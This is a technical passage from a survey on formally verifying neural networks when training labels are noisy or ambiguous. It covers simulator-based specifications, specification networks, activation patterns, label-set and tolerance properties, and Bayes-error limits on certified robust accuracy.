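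Part of the overstatement comes from the cells, since even a perfect network would get an error bound as wide as the interval of true answers in its cell. Smaller cells tighten the bounds but take longer to verify in total because there are more of them. Very large cells are also slow because each one is harder to verify. Each new feature of the world multiplies the number of cells. Adding the camera's height, divided into 100 steps, would turn 960,000 cells into 96 million.

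This guarantee covers every image that the simulated camera could record, while local robustness covers only the surroundings of chosen images. But it replaces label error with modelling error. The simulated road has no traffic, shadows or bends, and the proof does not cover images that contain them. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether the simulated camera could have recorded a given image, but it is easy to check whether the image lies inside one of the boxes. If it does, the network's output lies in the interval computed for that box, close to its output for an image that the simulator could produce. We still have to assume that the camera that took the real image was in a similar position.

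*CAMUS* takes a related approach but puts the simulator inside the property itself. For a perception network p that should recover the simulator's settings from an image, the property is

for all s in S: ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

where g(s) is now a single image. The norm can ignore settings that don't matter, such as decorative details. A verifier that receives g as a formula can reason about it together with the network, with no need for boxes. As a demonstration, Girard-Satabin and colleagues used tiny black-and-white images in which each white pixel was an obstacle, and required the network to raise an alert for any obstacle in the lower half. For images of 7 by 7 pixels, the network trained on 500 of the 19,650 possible examples. A general-purpose logic solver then proved in just over seven minutes that the network would never miss an obstacle. Three other solvers failed to finish within an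 hour.

In that example an obstacle is a white pixel by definition, so there is no doubt about what counts as one. A realistic simulator is a large program that somebody would have to express as a formula a solver can use. Its pedestrians would also have to resemble real ones. If every simulated pedestrian stands upright, a network may satisfy the property and still miss a crouching child. Unlike a wrong label, though, a simulator's assumption is written down in one place, where an engineer can inspect it, change it and run the proof again.

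### A second network as the specification

Where neither rules nor a simulator will do, Xie, Kersting and Neider propose a specification network, which is a second network that recognises the situation a property is about. If g detects stop signs and f controls the car, the property becomes

for all x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate"

Because g learned what a stop sign is from labels, its mistakes become part of the property, even though using g seems to avoid the problem of defining a stop sign in pixels.

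If g detects a sign where there is none, the property requires the car to slow down for no reason. This will often produce a counterexample, which a person can inspect and dismiss. But if g misses a sign, the property requires nothing for that image, so no counterexample can reveal the mistake.

The danger is greatest when both networks make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 5% of stop signs. If the misses are independent, f also fails on about 5% of the signs that g detects. The property is then false, and a complete verifier will find a counterexample, given enough time. But if both networks miss the same signs, perhaps because annotators always skipped signs partly hidden by trees, f may slow the car for every sign that g detects. The verifier can then prove the property even though the car fails to slow down for 5% of stop signs.

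Xie, Kersting and Neider therefore advise training g on a different dataset from f and preferably giving it a different design. This removes errors found in only one dataset, but two datasets labeled under similar guidelines can still share errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply shared specification networks. A regulator could afford careful labeling, but any remaining error would affect every product checked against that network.

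Xie and colleagues trained small classifiers for traffic signs and handwritten digits, along with detectors for single classes. The property required that, for any possible input, the classifier must predict class c whenever the detector recognises c. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign classifiers but found counterexamples for the digit classifiers in every run that finished. They suspect that the low resolution of the sign images, 16 by 16 pixels, explains the difference. Such a property also holds if the detector never recognises anything, so a proof needs separate evidence that the detector works.

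A specification network doesn't always need labels. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it does this poorly for inputs unlike those it has seen. Xie and colleagues use one to restrict a property P to realistic inputs:

for all x: d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε ⇒ P(x, f(x))

where g(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x and d measures how far the copy is from the original. Without this restriction, counterexamples for the digit classifiers looked like random noise. With it, they looked like digits. Since an autoencoder learns from the images alone, wrong labels cannot affect it. It can say which inputs matter but not what the answer should be, so it works best with a property P that also avoids labels.

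### Patterns inside the network

Geng and colleagues derive a specification from the network being tested. In the networks they study, each internal neuron outputs max(0, z), so for any input it is either active (above zero) or inactive. Inputs of the same class tend to activate many of the same neurons. A neural activation pattern lists which neurons should be active and which should be inactive, and places no condition on the rest.

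To find a pattern for the digit 1, they run all training images labelled 1 through the network. A neuron goes on the active list if at least a share δ of those images activate it, and on the inactive list if at most 1 − δ do. The property is then

for all x that follow the pattern for class c: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every class j ≠ c

The set of inputs that follow a pattern can be large and irregular, whereas a neighbourhood is a small box around one image. A lower δ puts more neurons on the lists, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. The effect on the MNIST test images is large:

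| δ | Images labelled 1 that follow the pattern for 1 (of 1,135) | Images with other labels that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern as a 1, including inputs far from any training image. This one property covers 84% of the test images of the digit 1, while neighbourhoods of training images covered none. With δ = 1, the pattern is too loose and the verifier found counterexamples. For the other digits, patterns with δ = 0.99 cover between 71% and 82% of the test images, but up to four images with a different label also follow them.

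In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) later found a smaller advantage on a different task. They studied one region of the collision-avoidance problem where a single piece of advice is correct. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23% of that region, a pattern common to the three points covered 10.61%, and a pattern learned from the whole region covered 26.36%. They then enlarged the pattern by removing neurons from its lists one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier could still prove the property. This raised the coverage to 32.43%, leaving about two thirds of the region without a guarantee.

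Wrong labels can affect these patterns because labels decide which images contribute to which class. The threshold δ provides some protection against scattered mistakes. Suppose a neuron is active for every image that really shows a 1 and inactive for all others. If 0.5% of the images labelled 1 show something else, 99.5% of them activate the neuron, and it stays on the list at δ = 0.99. If 3% are wrong, only 97% activate it, and it drops off the list. The pattern then admits more inputs, and the verifier is more likely to find a counterexample. Lowering δ to 0.95 brings the neuron back, but it also adds neurons that vary among genuine 1s, which reduces coverage. Scattered errors can therefore reduce coverage or make proofs fail, but they don't lead to a false guarantee.

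Consistent errors are more dangerous. If annotators labelled every red car "truck" and the network learned the same error, images of red cars help to define the pattern for trucks. The network outputs "truck" for them, and the proof succeeds. The property connects the network's internal state with its output, so it too compares the network with itself, even though it was derived from labelled data. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern for 1 could serve as a machine-checkable definition of that digit. This goes too far, because the pattern may also admit meaningless images that the network classifies as a 1.

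However, patterns can help find wrong labels. Some MNIST test images follow the pattern of a class other than their label, and Geng and colleagues show several where a person would choose the network's answer over the label. As with confident learning, this only produces candidates for a person to check.

### From vectors to the world

All the formulas above are about lists of numbers, but people care about roads, salaries and aircraft. Cordeiro and colleagues call the distance between the two the embedding gap. They describe a system as three functions in a row. An embedding e turns a situation in the world into an input vector, the network f turns this into an output vector, and a function u turns the output into a decision. The aim is that

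u(f(e(p))) ≈ H(p)

for every situation p, where H(p) is the right decision. A verifier examines f alone, so a statement about the world also depends on e and u.

Suppose the small network's input is x = 1 − d/100, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest object. The requirement "if the nearest object is 60 to 80 metres away, report clear" then becomes "if x lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the output is at most 2", and the network satisfies this property. Later, someone installs a sensor with twice the range, so that x = 1 − d/200, and leaves the property file unchanged. The verifier still proves the property, but the proof now applies to objects 120 to 160 metres away. An object 60 to 80 metres away now gives an x between 0.6 and 0.7 and an output of at least 2.2, so the system reports an obstacle, violating the original requirement.

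For a distance sensor, an engineer can write e as a formula and check it, but for a camera, e includes the whole scene, the light and the lens. Yang and Rinard use a simulator as a simplified version of e, as does *CAMUS*. Other work relies on labels, since a photograph's label may be the only record of what its pixels represent. A wrong label therefore misstates how the input vector relates to the world.

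Specification languages address part of this problem. VNN-LIB, the standard format for verification properties, describes only vectors. In version 1.0, a query could refer to only one network, used once, so it could not express dependency fairness, monotonicity or global robustness, which all need the network's output for two inputs. Users worked around this by merging copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that users then verify a different file from the one they deploy, and that the verifier cannot reuse results from one copy when analysing the other.

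Version 2.0 removes this obstacle by letting a query declare two copies of the same network or several different networks, and refer to values in hidden layers. Specification networks and activation patterns need these features. The new version also requires users to state which kind of numbers the network uses. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks round their results, so a proof may not hold for the deployed network. Under Roy and colleagues' rules, a verifier may assume exact arithmetic only if the query declares its numbers as "real", which records that the user accepted the risk.

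*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every benchmark in the main track of the July 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification. The verifiers could read most of these and used version 1.0 for the rest. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

The new version of VNN-LIB still has no way to refer to a dataset or to units such as metres. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, fill part of this gap by translating readable specifications into queries for verifiers. Both can load a dataset directly, so a robustness specification takes a few dozen lines, compared with a couple of thousand for a single image in VNN-LIB 1.0. When Cordeiro and colleagues compared the two languages in January 2025, CAISAR worked with many more verifiers, but Vehicle could check before verification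 that input and output dimensions matched. Vehicle could also pass a proved property to Agda, a program for writing and checking proofs. An engineer can define the conversion from metres to sensor readings in Agda and use the network's property to prove a statement about the whole system, so a change of sensor would visibly break the proof.

However, neither language corrects the labels it loads, so an engineer who doubts a label but still wants to use it has to specify a required output that allows for error in the label.

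## Writing the required answer as a label set or a tolerance

In the earlier example, the box edge is recorded at column 200, but its true position may be anywhere from column 190 to 210. The car's software needs an output within 15 pixels of the true edge, so the engineer has to decide how the property should treat every possible position of the edge.

### Every admissible answer, or at least one

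The engineer can require the output to be within 15 pixels of every admissible position. Only columns 195 to 205 are close enough to both 190 and 210. Alternatively, the engineer can require it to be within 15 pixels of at least one admissible position, which allows anything from 175 to 225. If A is the set of admissible labels and T is the tolerance, these two properties are

strict: for all x in the neighbourhood and all y in A: |f(x) − y| ≤ T

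lenient: for all x in the neighbourhood, there is a y in A with |f(x) − y| ≤ T

Assume for now that the true answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood and that A contains it. A proof of the strict property then shows that the error is at most 15 pixels, wherever in A the edge is. A proof of the lenient property gives a much weaker guarantee, since an output of 225 satisfies the property but is off by 35 pixels if the edge is at 190.

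Only the strict property can produce counterexamples that are false alarms. An output of 226 violates the lenient property and is certainly an error, because it is too far from every admissible position. An output of 206 violates the strict property, but it is an error only if the edge lies to the left of column 191.

Both properties are easy to give to a verifier. *Learning from Interval Targets* (Pukdee, Ke and Gupta, 2025) shows that if the interval of admissible values has midpoint m and half-width w, the largest possible error of an output is |f(x) − m| + w. The strict property is therefore |f(x) − m| ≤ T − w, and the lenient one is |f(x) − m| ≤ T + w. If w is larger than T, no output can satisfy the strict property. For example, when T is 8 pixels, no column is within T of both 190 and 210.

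The same choice arises in training. *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) observes that a prediction has a set of possible losses when its label is imprecise. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, training on the smallest possible loss generally worked well when the true value could be anywhere in the interval, and training on the largest worked best when the true value was near the middle. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) keeps both options by training one network with two outputs, one for the least favourable admissible labels and one for the most favourable. An engineer can likewise verify both the strict and the lenient property. If only the lenient one holds, the labels are too imprecise to show whether the network is accurate enough.

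An engineer who is unsure of the margin can safely widen it for the strict property, but not for the lenient one. Widening A makes the strict property harder to satisfy, so a proof of it still establishes what was intended. But it makes the lenient property easier to satisfy, and if A contains every possible answer, the lenient property is always true.

### A tolerance for measurements

The true answer usually changes a little within a neighbourhood, and the tolerance has to allow for this. Let g(x) be the true answer for input x, and let y₀ be the label recorded at the centre x₀ of a cell, which is a neighbourhood of radius r. Suppose that

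- the label is within δ of the truth, so |y₀ − g(x₀)| ≤ δ;
- the true answer changes by at most L per unit of input distance, so |g(x₀) − g(x)| ≤ L · r everywhere in the cell; and
- a verifier has proved that |f(x) − y₀| ≤ τ everywhere in the cell.

The network's error at x is at most the sum of three gaps, from its output to the label, from the label to the truth at the centre, and from there to the truth at x:

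|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − y₀| + |y₀ − g(x₀)| + |g(x₀) − g(x)| ≤ τ + δ + Lr

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from several sensor readings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The labels are accurate to δ = 0.3 m. The true distance changes by at most L = 40 m per unit of input, and the cell has radius r = 0.005, so the true distance differs from its value at the centre by at most Lr = 0.2 m. If the verifier proves that the output stays within τ = 0.5 m of the label, the error is at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.0 m anywhere in the cell. This bound can't be tightened without more information, because all three gaps may be in the same direction. For example, if the label is 20.0 m, the true distance may be 19.7 m at the centre and 19.5 m at the edge of the cell, where the network may output 20.5 m.

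The engineer calculates τ from the requirement. If the system can tolerate an error of 1.0 m, the property must use τ = 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5 m. If the labels are accurate only to 0.6 m instead of 0.3 m, τ falls to 0.2 m. At 0.9 m, τ would be negative, so no proof based on that label alone can establish the requirement.

A small τ can also make a perfect network fail. Its output equals g(x), which can differ from the label by up to δ + Lr. To guarantee that a perfect network passes, τ must be at least δ + Lr, so the requirement must allow an error of at least 2(δ + Lr), which is exactly 1.0 m in the example. With δ = 0.6 m and τ = 0.2 m, a network would have to reproduce some of the annotators' mistakes to satisfy the property.

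Better labels, smaller cells and neighbouring labels all help. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) bounds an unknown function by combining the limits implied by all its noisy samples. Suppose a second label, 0.0025 away from the centre, is 20.5 m. The truth there is at least 20.2 m, and it can change by at most 0.1 m between there and the centre, so the truth at the centre is at least 20.1 m. The centre's own label implies that the truth there is at most 20.3 m. The admissible interval shrinks from 0.6 m to 0.2 m, and the property can now accept outputs from 19.5 to 20.9 m instead of 19.5 to 20.5 m.

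If the second label had been 21.0 m, the true value at the centre would have to be at least 20.6 m and at most 20.3 m, which is impossible. Then either δ or L is too small, perhaps because one label contains a gross error, such as a mistyped digit.

L is the hardest of these numbers to justify. If the inputs are exact, the formula that Jin and colleagues use to estimate it from noisy data becomes

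L̂ = the largest value of (|y_j − y_k| − 2δ) / ‖x_j − x_k‖ over all pairs of samples

or zero if that value is negative. Two labels that differ by 1.0 m at inputs 0.01 apart give (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.01 = 40 m per unit. However, L̂ is only the smallest L that the data allow, and the function may change faster between samples. Jin and colleagues therefore look for a guarantee that the estimate is right with high probability. An L derived from physics or from the sensor's design would be safer. Sometimes no finite L exists. The distance to the nearest object jumps when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the bound does not apply to a cell that contains such a jump.

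### A set of classes

With classes, a prediction usually can't be close to two answers at once. If an image may show a 1 or a 7, no prediction equals both, so no network can satisfy the strict property. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* has this limitation in its version for classifiers, which guarantees a correct answer for a cell only where a single true class is possible.

The lenient property is still available. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, use a set E(x₀) of acceptable classes for the original image and require that

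for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ the predicted class for x is in E(x₀)

The verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an x in the neighbourhood for which

some class i outside E(x₀) has f_i(x) ≥ f_j(x) for every class j in E(x₀)

If E(x₀) = {1, 7}, the verifier searches for an altered image in which one of the other eight digits scores at least as high as both 1 and 7. If E(x₀) contains only the original class, the property is ordinary local robustness.

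In one of their examples, the network classifies an image as a 7. When the verifier checks the ordinary property, it finds an altered copy that the network classifies as a 1, but the copy could reasonably be either digit. When the property allows both 1 and 7, the verifier finds a copy that the network classifies as an 8, which is a real mistake.

A label set can also help a verifier that uses over-approximations. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) describes a network whose score lies between 1 and 3 for "stop sign" and between 2 and 4 for "yield sign". These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot determine which sign scores higher. But if every other score stays below 2, the prediction must be one of the two, and the verifier can prove the property for the set {stop, yield} without further work.

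The set-valued property allows the prediction to change from one acceptable class to another within the neighbourhood. This is harmless if both answers are defensible. But if the image has one true class and the annotators don't know which, a network that switches between 1 and 7 is wrong for part of the neighbourhood. An engineer can rule this out by requiring the network to predict the same class from the set throughout the neighbourhood, but this stricter property raises more false alarms on ambiguous images.

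### How often the ordinary property raises a false alarm

Afzal and colleagues measured how many counterexamples to ordinary local robustness are defensible. They ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks from the annual verification competition, using 1,000 random images from each dataset. The perturbation radius was 0.03 or 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

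There were too many counterexamples for people to judge, so Afzal and colleagues used an ensemble of other classifiers in place of the expert. A counterexample counted as defensible if at least three of the nine MNIST classifiers, or four of the 13 CIFAR-10 classifiers, gave the same answer as the network under test. If no class had that much support, they lowered the threshold. They then checked the ensemble's decisions by eye for one network from each dataset, at radius 0.03.

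| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| Defensible according to the ensemble | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (1.95%) |
| Of these, defensible on manual check | 35 | 8 |
| Defensible cases that the ensemble missed | 44 | 27 |
| All defensible cases on manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports rates of 6.9% and 1.95% for the two datasets, but these figures match only these two networks. Pooling all the networks and radii gives 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10. The paper also reports a manual rate of 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match its own counts.

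Afzal and colleagues then ran the verifier on the same MNIST network with the set-valued property and judged the new counterexamples by eye. Only 22 of 682 (3.2%) were defensible, and the number of genuine errors rose from 616 to 660. For many images, the ordinary search had stopped at a defensible counterexample even though a genuine error could also be found.

They conclude that ordinary robustness is too conservative and can prevent a verifier from approving a trustworthy network. Their results for this network support a weaker conclusion, since the verifier proved the ordinary property for 294 of 993 images and the set-valued one for 307. The network was still almost as far from passing, and the main benefit was a more useful list of errors.

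### Whether an ensemble can replace an expert

The manual check suggests the ensemble is a poor substitute. It accepted 35 of the 79 defensible cases on MNIST and 8 of the 35 on CIFAR-10. Of all the cases it accepted, about a quarter on MNIST and a third on CIFAR-10 were real errors.

When the ensemble supplies the set for a property, as with a specification network, a missing class only causes false alarms, but a wrong class hides real errors. A high threshold for admitting a class is therefore safer. Lowering the threshold until some class qualifies, as in this experiment, risks admitting wrong classes for the images on which the classifiers agree least. It would be better to send those images to a person.

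Classifiers trained on the same labels as the network under test tend to share its consistent errors, such as labelling red cars "truck". A property that uses the set E(x₀) then requires the wrong answer, just as one that uses the original label would, and adding more classifiers doesn't help. Disagreement among classifiers may also reflect differences in how they were trained, and they can disagree on an image that a person would find easy to label.

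An ensemble is still useful for sorting thousands of counterexamples so that people can review the doubtful ones first. For specifying the property itself, label sets based on several people's answers are better evidence. Conformal prediction can build sets that contain the true label with a stated probability, but it needs reliable labels for calibration.

### Groups of classes that may be confused

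Instead of choosing a set for each image, an engineer can choose groups of classes once for the whole task. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, call these groups affinity sets. Let F^k(x) be the k classes with the highest scores. A network has affinity robustness at x₀ if, for some k and some affinity set S,

F^k(x₀) ⊆ S, and F^k(x) = F^k(x₀) for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 5.0 for 1, 4.8 for 7 and at most 2.0 for every other digit, and the difference between any two scores can change by at most 1.5 in the neighbourhood. The prediction may switch from 1 to 7, so ordinary robustness is unproved. But 1 and 7 both still score higher than every other digit, so the network passes with k = 2 and {1, 7} as an affinity set.

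Affinity robustness differs from the property that Afzal and colleagues use. If an image is plainly a 7, their set of acceptable labels is {7}, so a switch to 1 is a violation, but the affinity set {1, 7} would allow it. Affinity robustness can also fail where their property holds. Suppose 1 and 7 are both acceptable and the prediction switches only between them. If 8 sometimes takes second place, the top two classes change and affinity robustness fails.

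Like the other properties that compare a network with itself, affinity robustness can be checked without a label but can't show that the network's answer is right. Leino and Fredrikson therefore use labels when they score a network, counting an image as a success only if its label belongs to the certified group.

One test of the idea used EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images in ten classes. Each image has one label, but many show a road crossing a field or a river. A network trained for ordinary robustness could not be certified on 39% of the test images labelled "highway".

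| Dataset | Permitted confusions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | None | 74.9% |
| EuroSAT | Any class with highway and river | 79.8% |
| EuroSAT | The same, plus the two crop classes | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classes in the same published category | 32.3% |

Part of each gain comes from the easier test. The EuroSAT groups were chosen by looking at test images that the ordinary network had failed to certify, so they may allow for the network's weaknesses as well as the ambiguity of the labels. The CIFAR-100 groups are more convincing in this respect because the dataset's creators had already sorted its 100 classes into 20 categories.

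Grouping labels also assumes that confusing them is equally acceptable in both directions. Marzari and colleagues group stop and yield signs as "critical" signs, and acknowledge that such a hierarchy depends on the analyst's judgement. A car that treats a yield sign as a stop sign loses a few seconds, but one that treats a stop sign as a yield sign may drive into a junction. They suggest that the car could stop for either sign, which would make the group safe, but then the guarantee depends on software outside the network.

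For images, a similar hierarchy can apply to each pixel. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) classifies the pixels in many noisy copies of an image. It certifies a coarser class for any pixel whose finer class varies too much across the copies, where an ordinary method would give no answer.

### Grading errors by their meaning

A table of costs can express the difference between the two road-sign errors. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) assigns a cost to each pair of true and predicted classes, and certifies an image if its labelled class outscores every class that has a nonzero cost for that label. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) provides such certificates by classifying noisy copies of the input.

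Assigning penalties to wrong answers also makes the strict property usable for classes. Suppose annotators cannot tell whether a sign says stop or yield. Answering "stop" has a penalty of 0 if the sign is a stop sign and 1 if it is a yield sign, while answering "yield" has a penalty of 10 if it is a stop sign and 0 if it is a yield sign. If the engineer allows a penalty of at most 1 under every admissible label, only "stop" passes of these two answers. The strict property therefore requires the cautious answer, whereas the lenient property would accept either.

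Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, grade errors by how far apart two classes are in meaning. They argue that a self-driving car may mistake a dog for a cat but must not mistake a tree for another car. If d(i, j) is the distance between classes i and j, and P(j|x) is the probability that the network gives to class j, their property for an image with the label i is

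for all x in the neighbourhood: Σ_j d(i, j) · P(j|x) ≤ η

The left side is the expected distance between the label and the network's answer. Suppose the label is "cat", and the network gives cat a probability of 0.6, dog 0.3 and truck 0.1. If dog is 0.2 away from cat and truck is 0.9 away, the expected distance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.15.

For CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues took the distances from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and set η to 0.23 so that animals counted as similar to one another, as did vehicles. The two networks they compared had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but the verifier proved the property for 93.5% of test images with one network and 84.3% with the other.

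This property still relies on the label, but we can bound the effect of a labelling error if the distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two classes is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. As with measurements, if the true class is at most δ away from the label, the expected distance from the truth is at most η + δ. For example, if annotators confuse deer with horses, and the two are 0.1 apart, a proof with η = 0.23 guarantees an expected distance from the truth of at most 0.33. If an annotator accidentally records a deer as a truck, δ is large and the proof guarantees almost nothing about the distance from the truth.

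The distances need as much care as the labels. WordNet measures similarity of meaning, but two road signs with similar meanings can require opposite actions. An average distance can also stay low despite a rare but serious error. With the distances above, a network that gives "truck" a probability of 0.25 and "cat" the rest has an expected distance of 0.225, so it passes.

When a network's answers feed into a calculation, the calculation can supply the distances between labels. For a system that reads handwritten digits and adds them, Qin and colleagues require the expected error in the sum of two digits to be at most 1. Reading an 8 as a 9 changes the sum by 1, while reading a 1 as a 7 changes it by 6. Nobody has to judge which digits look alike, but this property is harder to verify. At a radius of 6/255, the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample for about 13% of the test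 cases, compared with less than 1% for the property based on word meanings.

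## Choosing the neighbourhood size when labels are ambiguous or wrong

Most of the properties so far apply throughout a neighbourhood, so someone has to choose its radius. A proof for a very small radius covers almost nothing. But a large neighbourhood may contain inputs whose true class differs from the centre's, and the property then requires the network to misclassify them.

### A limit that needs no overlap

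Suppose inputs are single numbers spread evenly from 0 to 2, with those below 1 in class A and those above 1 in class B. A classifier that switches from A to B at 1 makes no mistakes. Suppose also that the verification property requires the predicted class to match an input's label everywhere within 0.1 of that input. The input 0.95 belongs to A, so the classifier must predict A from 0.85 to 1.05, even though everything above 1 belongs to B. The perfect classifier therefore violates the property for every input between 0.9 and 1.1, which is 10% of all inputs.

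No other classifier has higher robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which the network gives the recorded label throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy counts only the cases that a verifier can prove, so it is never higher than robust accuracy. If a classifier succeeds on one input from A and one from B, their neighbourhoods can't overlap, so the two inputs must be at least 0.2 apart. That leaves a gap of at least 0.2 in a range of length 2, which limits robust accuracy to 90%. Moving the switch to 1.1 would make the classifier succeed on the inputs just below 1, but it would then fail on everything from 1 to 1.2. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap, but it is right for only half the inputs.

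If annotators also flip 5% of the labels at random, a correct and stable prediction counts as a failure wherever the label is wrong. Measured robust accuracy then cannot exceed 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. The extra 4.5-point loss is a measurement error that correcting the test labels would remove. The first 10 points are lost because of the property itself and would be lost even with perfect labels. Only a smaller radius reduces that loss, which falls to 5 points at a radius of 0.05.

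### Robustness as fitting a blurred distribution

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, generalise this argument to classes that overlap. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach when some inputs have more than one possible label. Training for robustness, they argue, makes a classifier fit a blurred version of the data, in which every input spreads its label evenly over its neighbourhood. If p_k(x) is the density of inputs with label k at x, and v is a uniform density over a neighbourhood of zero, the blurred density is

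q_k(x) = ∫ p_k(x − t) · v(t) dt

In the example without flipped labels, the blurred data at 0.95 are 75% A and 25% B, because a quarter of the surrounding neighbourhood lies above 1. Blurring raises the Bayes error from zero to 2.5%.

Blurring can never lower the Bayes error. Before blurring, the best classifier can choose the most likely class separately for each input. Afterwards it has to choose one class for all the inputs that have been mixed together at x, so

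max_k q_k(x) ≤ ∫ max_k p_k(x − t) · v(t) dt

If we sum both sides over all x, the left side becomes the best possible accuracy on the blurred data. The right side becomes the best possible accuracy on the original data, because blurring doesn't change the total probability.

The blurred Bayes error is not itself the limit on robust accuracy. On blurred data, a classifier gets partial credit for being right in most of a neighbourhood, while robustness gives none. That is why the example has a blurred Bayes error of only 2.5% but loses 10% of its robust accuracy. Zhang and Sun therefore add a second formula, which amounts to

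ceiling = (1 − b) · (1 − u)

Here b is the share of inputs near a boundary, meaning the most likely class in the blurred data changes somewhere in the input's neighbourhood. u is the average probability, over the remaining inputs, that the label is not the most likely class. The example with flipped labels has b = 0.10 and u = 0.05, which again gives 85.5%.

Zhang and Sun first tested this on Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents whose densities are known exactly. With a radius of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The ceiling on robust accuracy was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. On Chan, an artificial dataset with finer detail, the same radius raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. Blurring also changed which class was most likely in the middle of that dataset, so a network that fitted the blurred data would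 give the wrong answer there. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, they computed a ceiling of 67.49%, while the best published certified accuracy at the time was 62.84%.

### Whether the ceiling holds

The formula can give a ceiling that is too low. Suppose class B fills the range from 0 to 2 except for the stretch from 0.9 to 1.1, which belongs to class A. At radius 0.1, every input from 0.8 to 1.2 is near a boundary, so the formula gives a ceiling of 80%. But a classifier that always predicts B is correct and stable on 90% of inputs. The formula relies on the best classifier having its boundaries where the blurred data have theirs, and this classifier has no boundaries. Ignoring one of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes would lose too much accuracy, but ignoring small pockets of a class might increase the share of inputs that are classified correctly and stably. The computed ceiling is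 therefore better treated as an estimate than as a proven limit.

It also depends on knowing the densities. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on each example and adds the bumps up. Each image has 3,072 numbers, and 50,000 training images are far too few to fill a space with that many dimensions, so the apparent overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the bumps are.

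Certified accuracies published since then remain below the ceiling. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports an average of 64.43% at the same radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives 65.08% as the best result in its comparison.

These results are weak support, however, because the ceiling is supposed to limit a network's actual robustness, whether or not a verifier can prove it. Networks trained only to resist attacks are very hard to verify. For one of De Palma's, a verifier proved robustness on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, yet a standard set of attacks failed to change the network's correct predictions on 73.26% of test images. Melis and colleagues report 73.62% for a similar network. If the ceiling of 67.49% were right, the attacks must have missed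 a counterexample for at least about 6% of the test images. That is possible, but the ceiling seems more likely to be too low.

Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which a prediction must match every label that could occur anywhere in the neighbourhood. As with the strict property for a set of classes, one ambiguous input makes this impossible, so the ceiling is at most the share of inputs with no ambiguity nearby. If annotators flip 5% of labels at random, every input has two possible labels and the ceiling is zero. Under the stricter definition, the measured results fell from 84.24% to less than 0.00001% on Moons and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sun suggest that such large drops may call for a different definition of robustness. The strict definition is unsuitable for noisy labels because it requires the network's prediction to match every label that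 an annotator could assign by mistake.

### Allowing a few exceptions

A looser requirement raises the upper limit on robust accuracy. In *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), a prediction counts as a success if it is correct at x and changes on no more than a share κ of the neighbourhood. This requirement is still a property of one input, unlike a probabilistic claim, which concerns a share of all inputs.

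With κ = 0.1, the one-dimensional example allows a tenth of each neighbourhood to fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Inputs then need to be only 0.08 away from it instead of 0.1, and the limit rises from 90% to 92%. In general, Zhang and Sun show that when a classifier is optimal for this property, each input that passes is also fully robust within a smaller radius,

r′ = r · (1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

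where n is the number of coordinates in the input and distance is the largest change in any coordinate. The limit for the looser property therefore cannot be higher than the limit for full robustness at r′.

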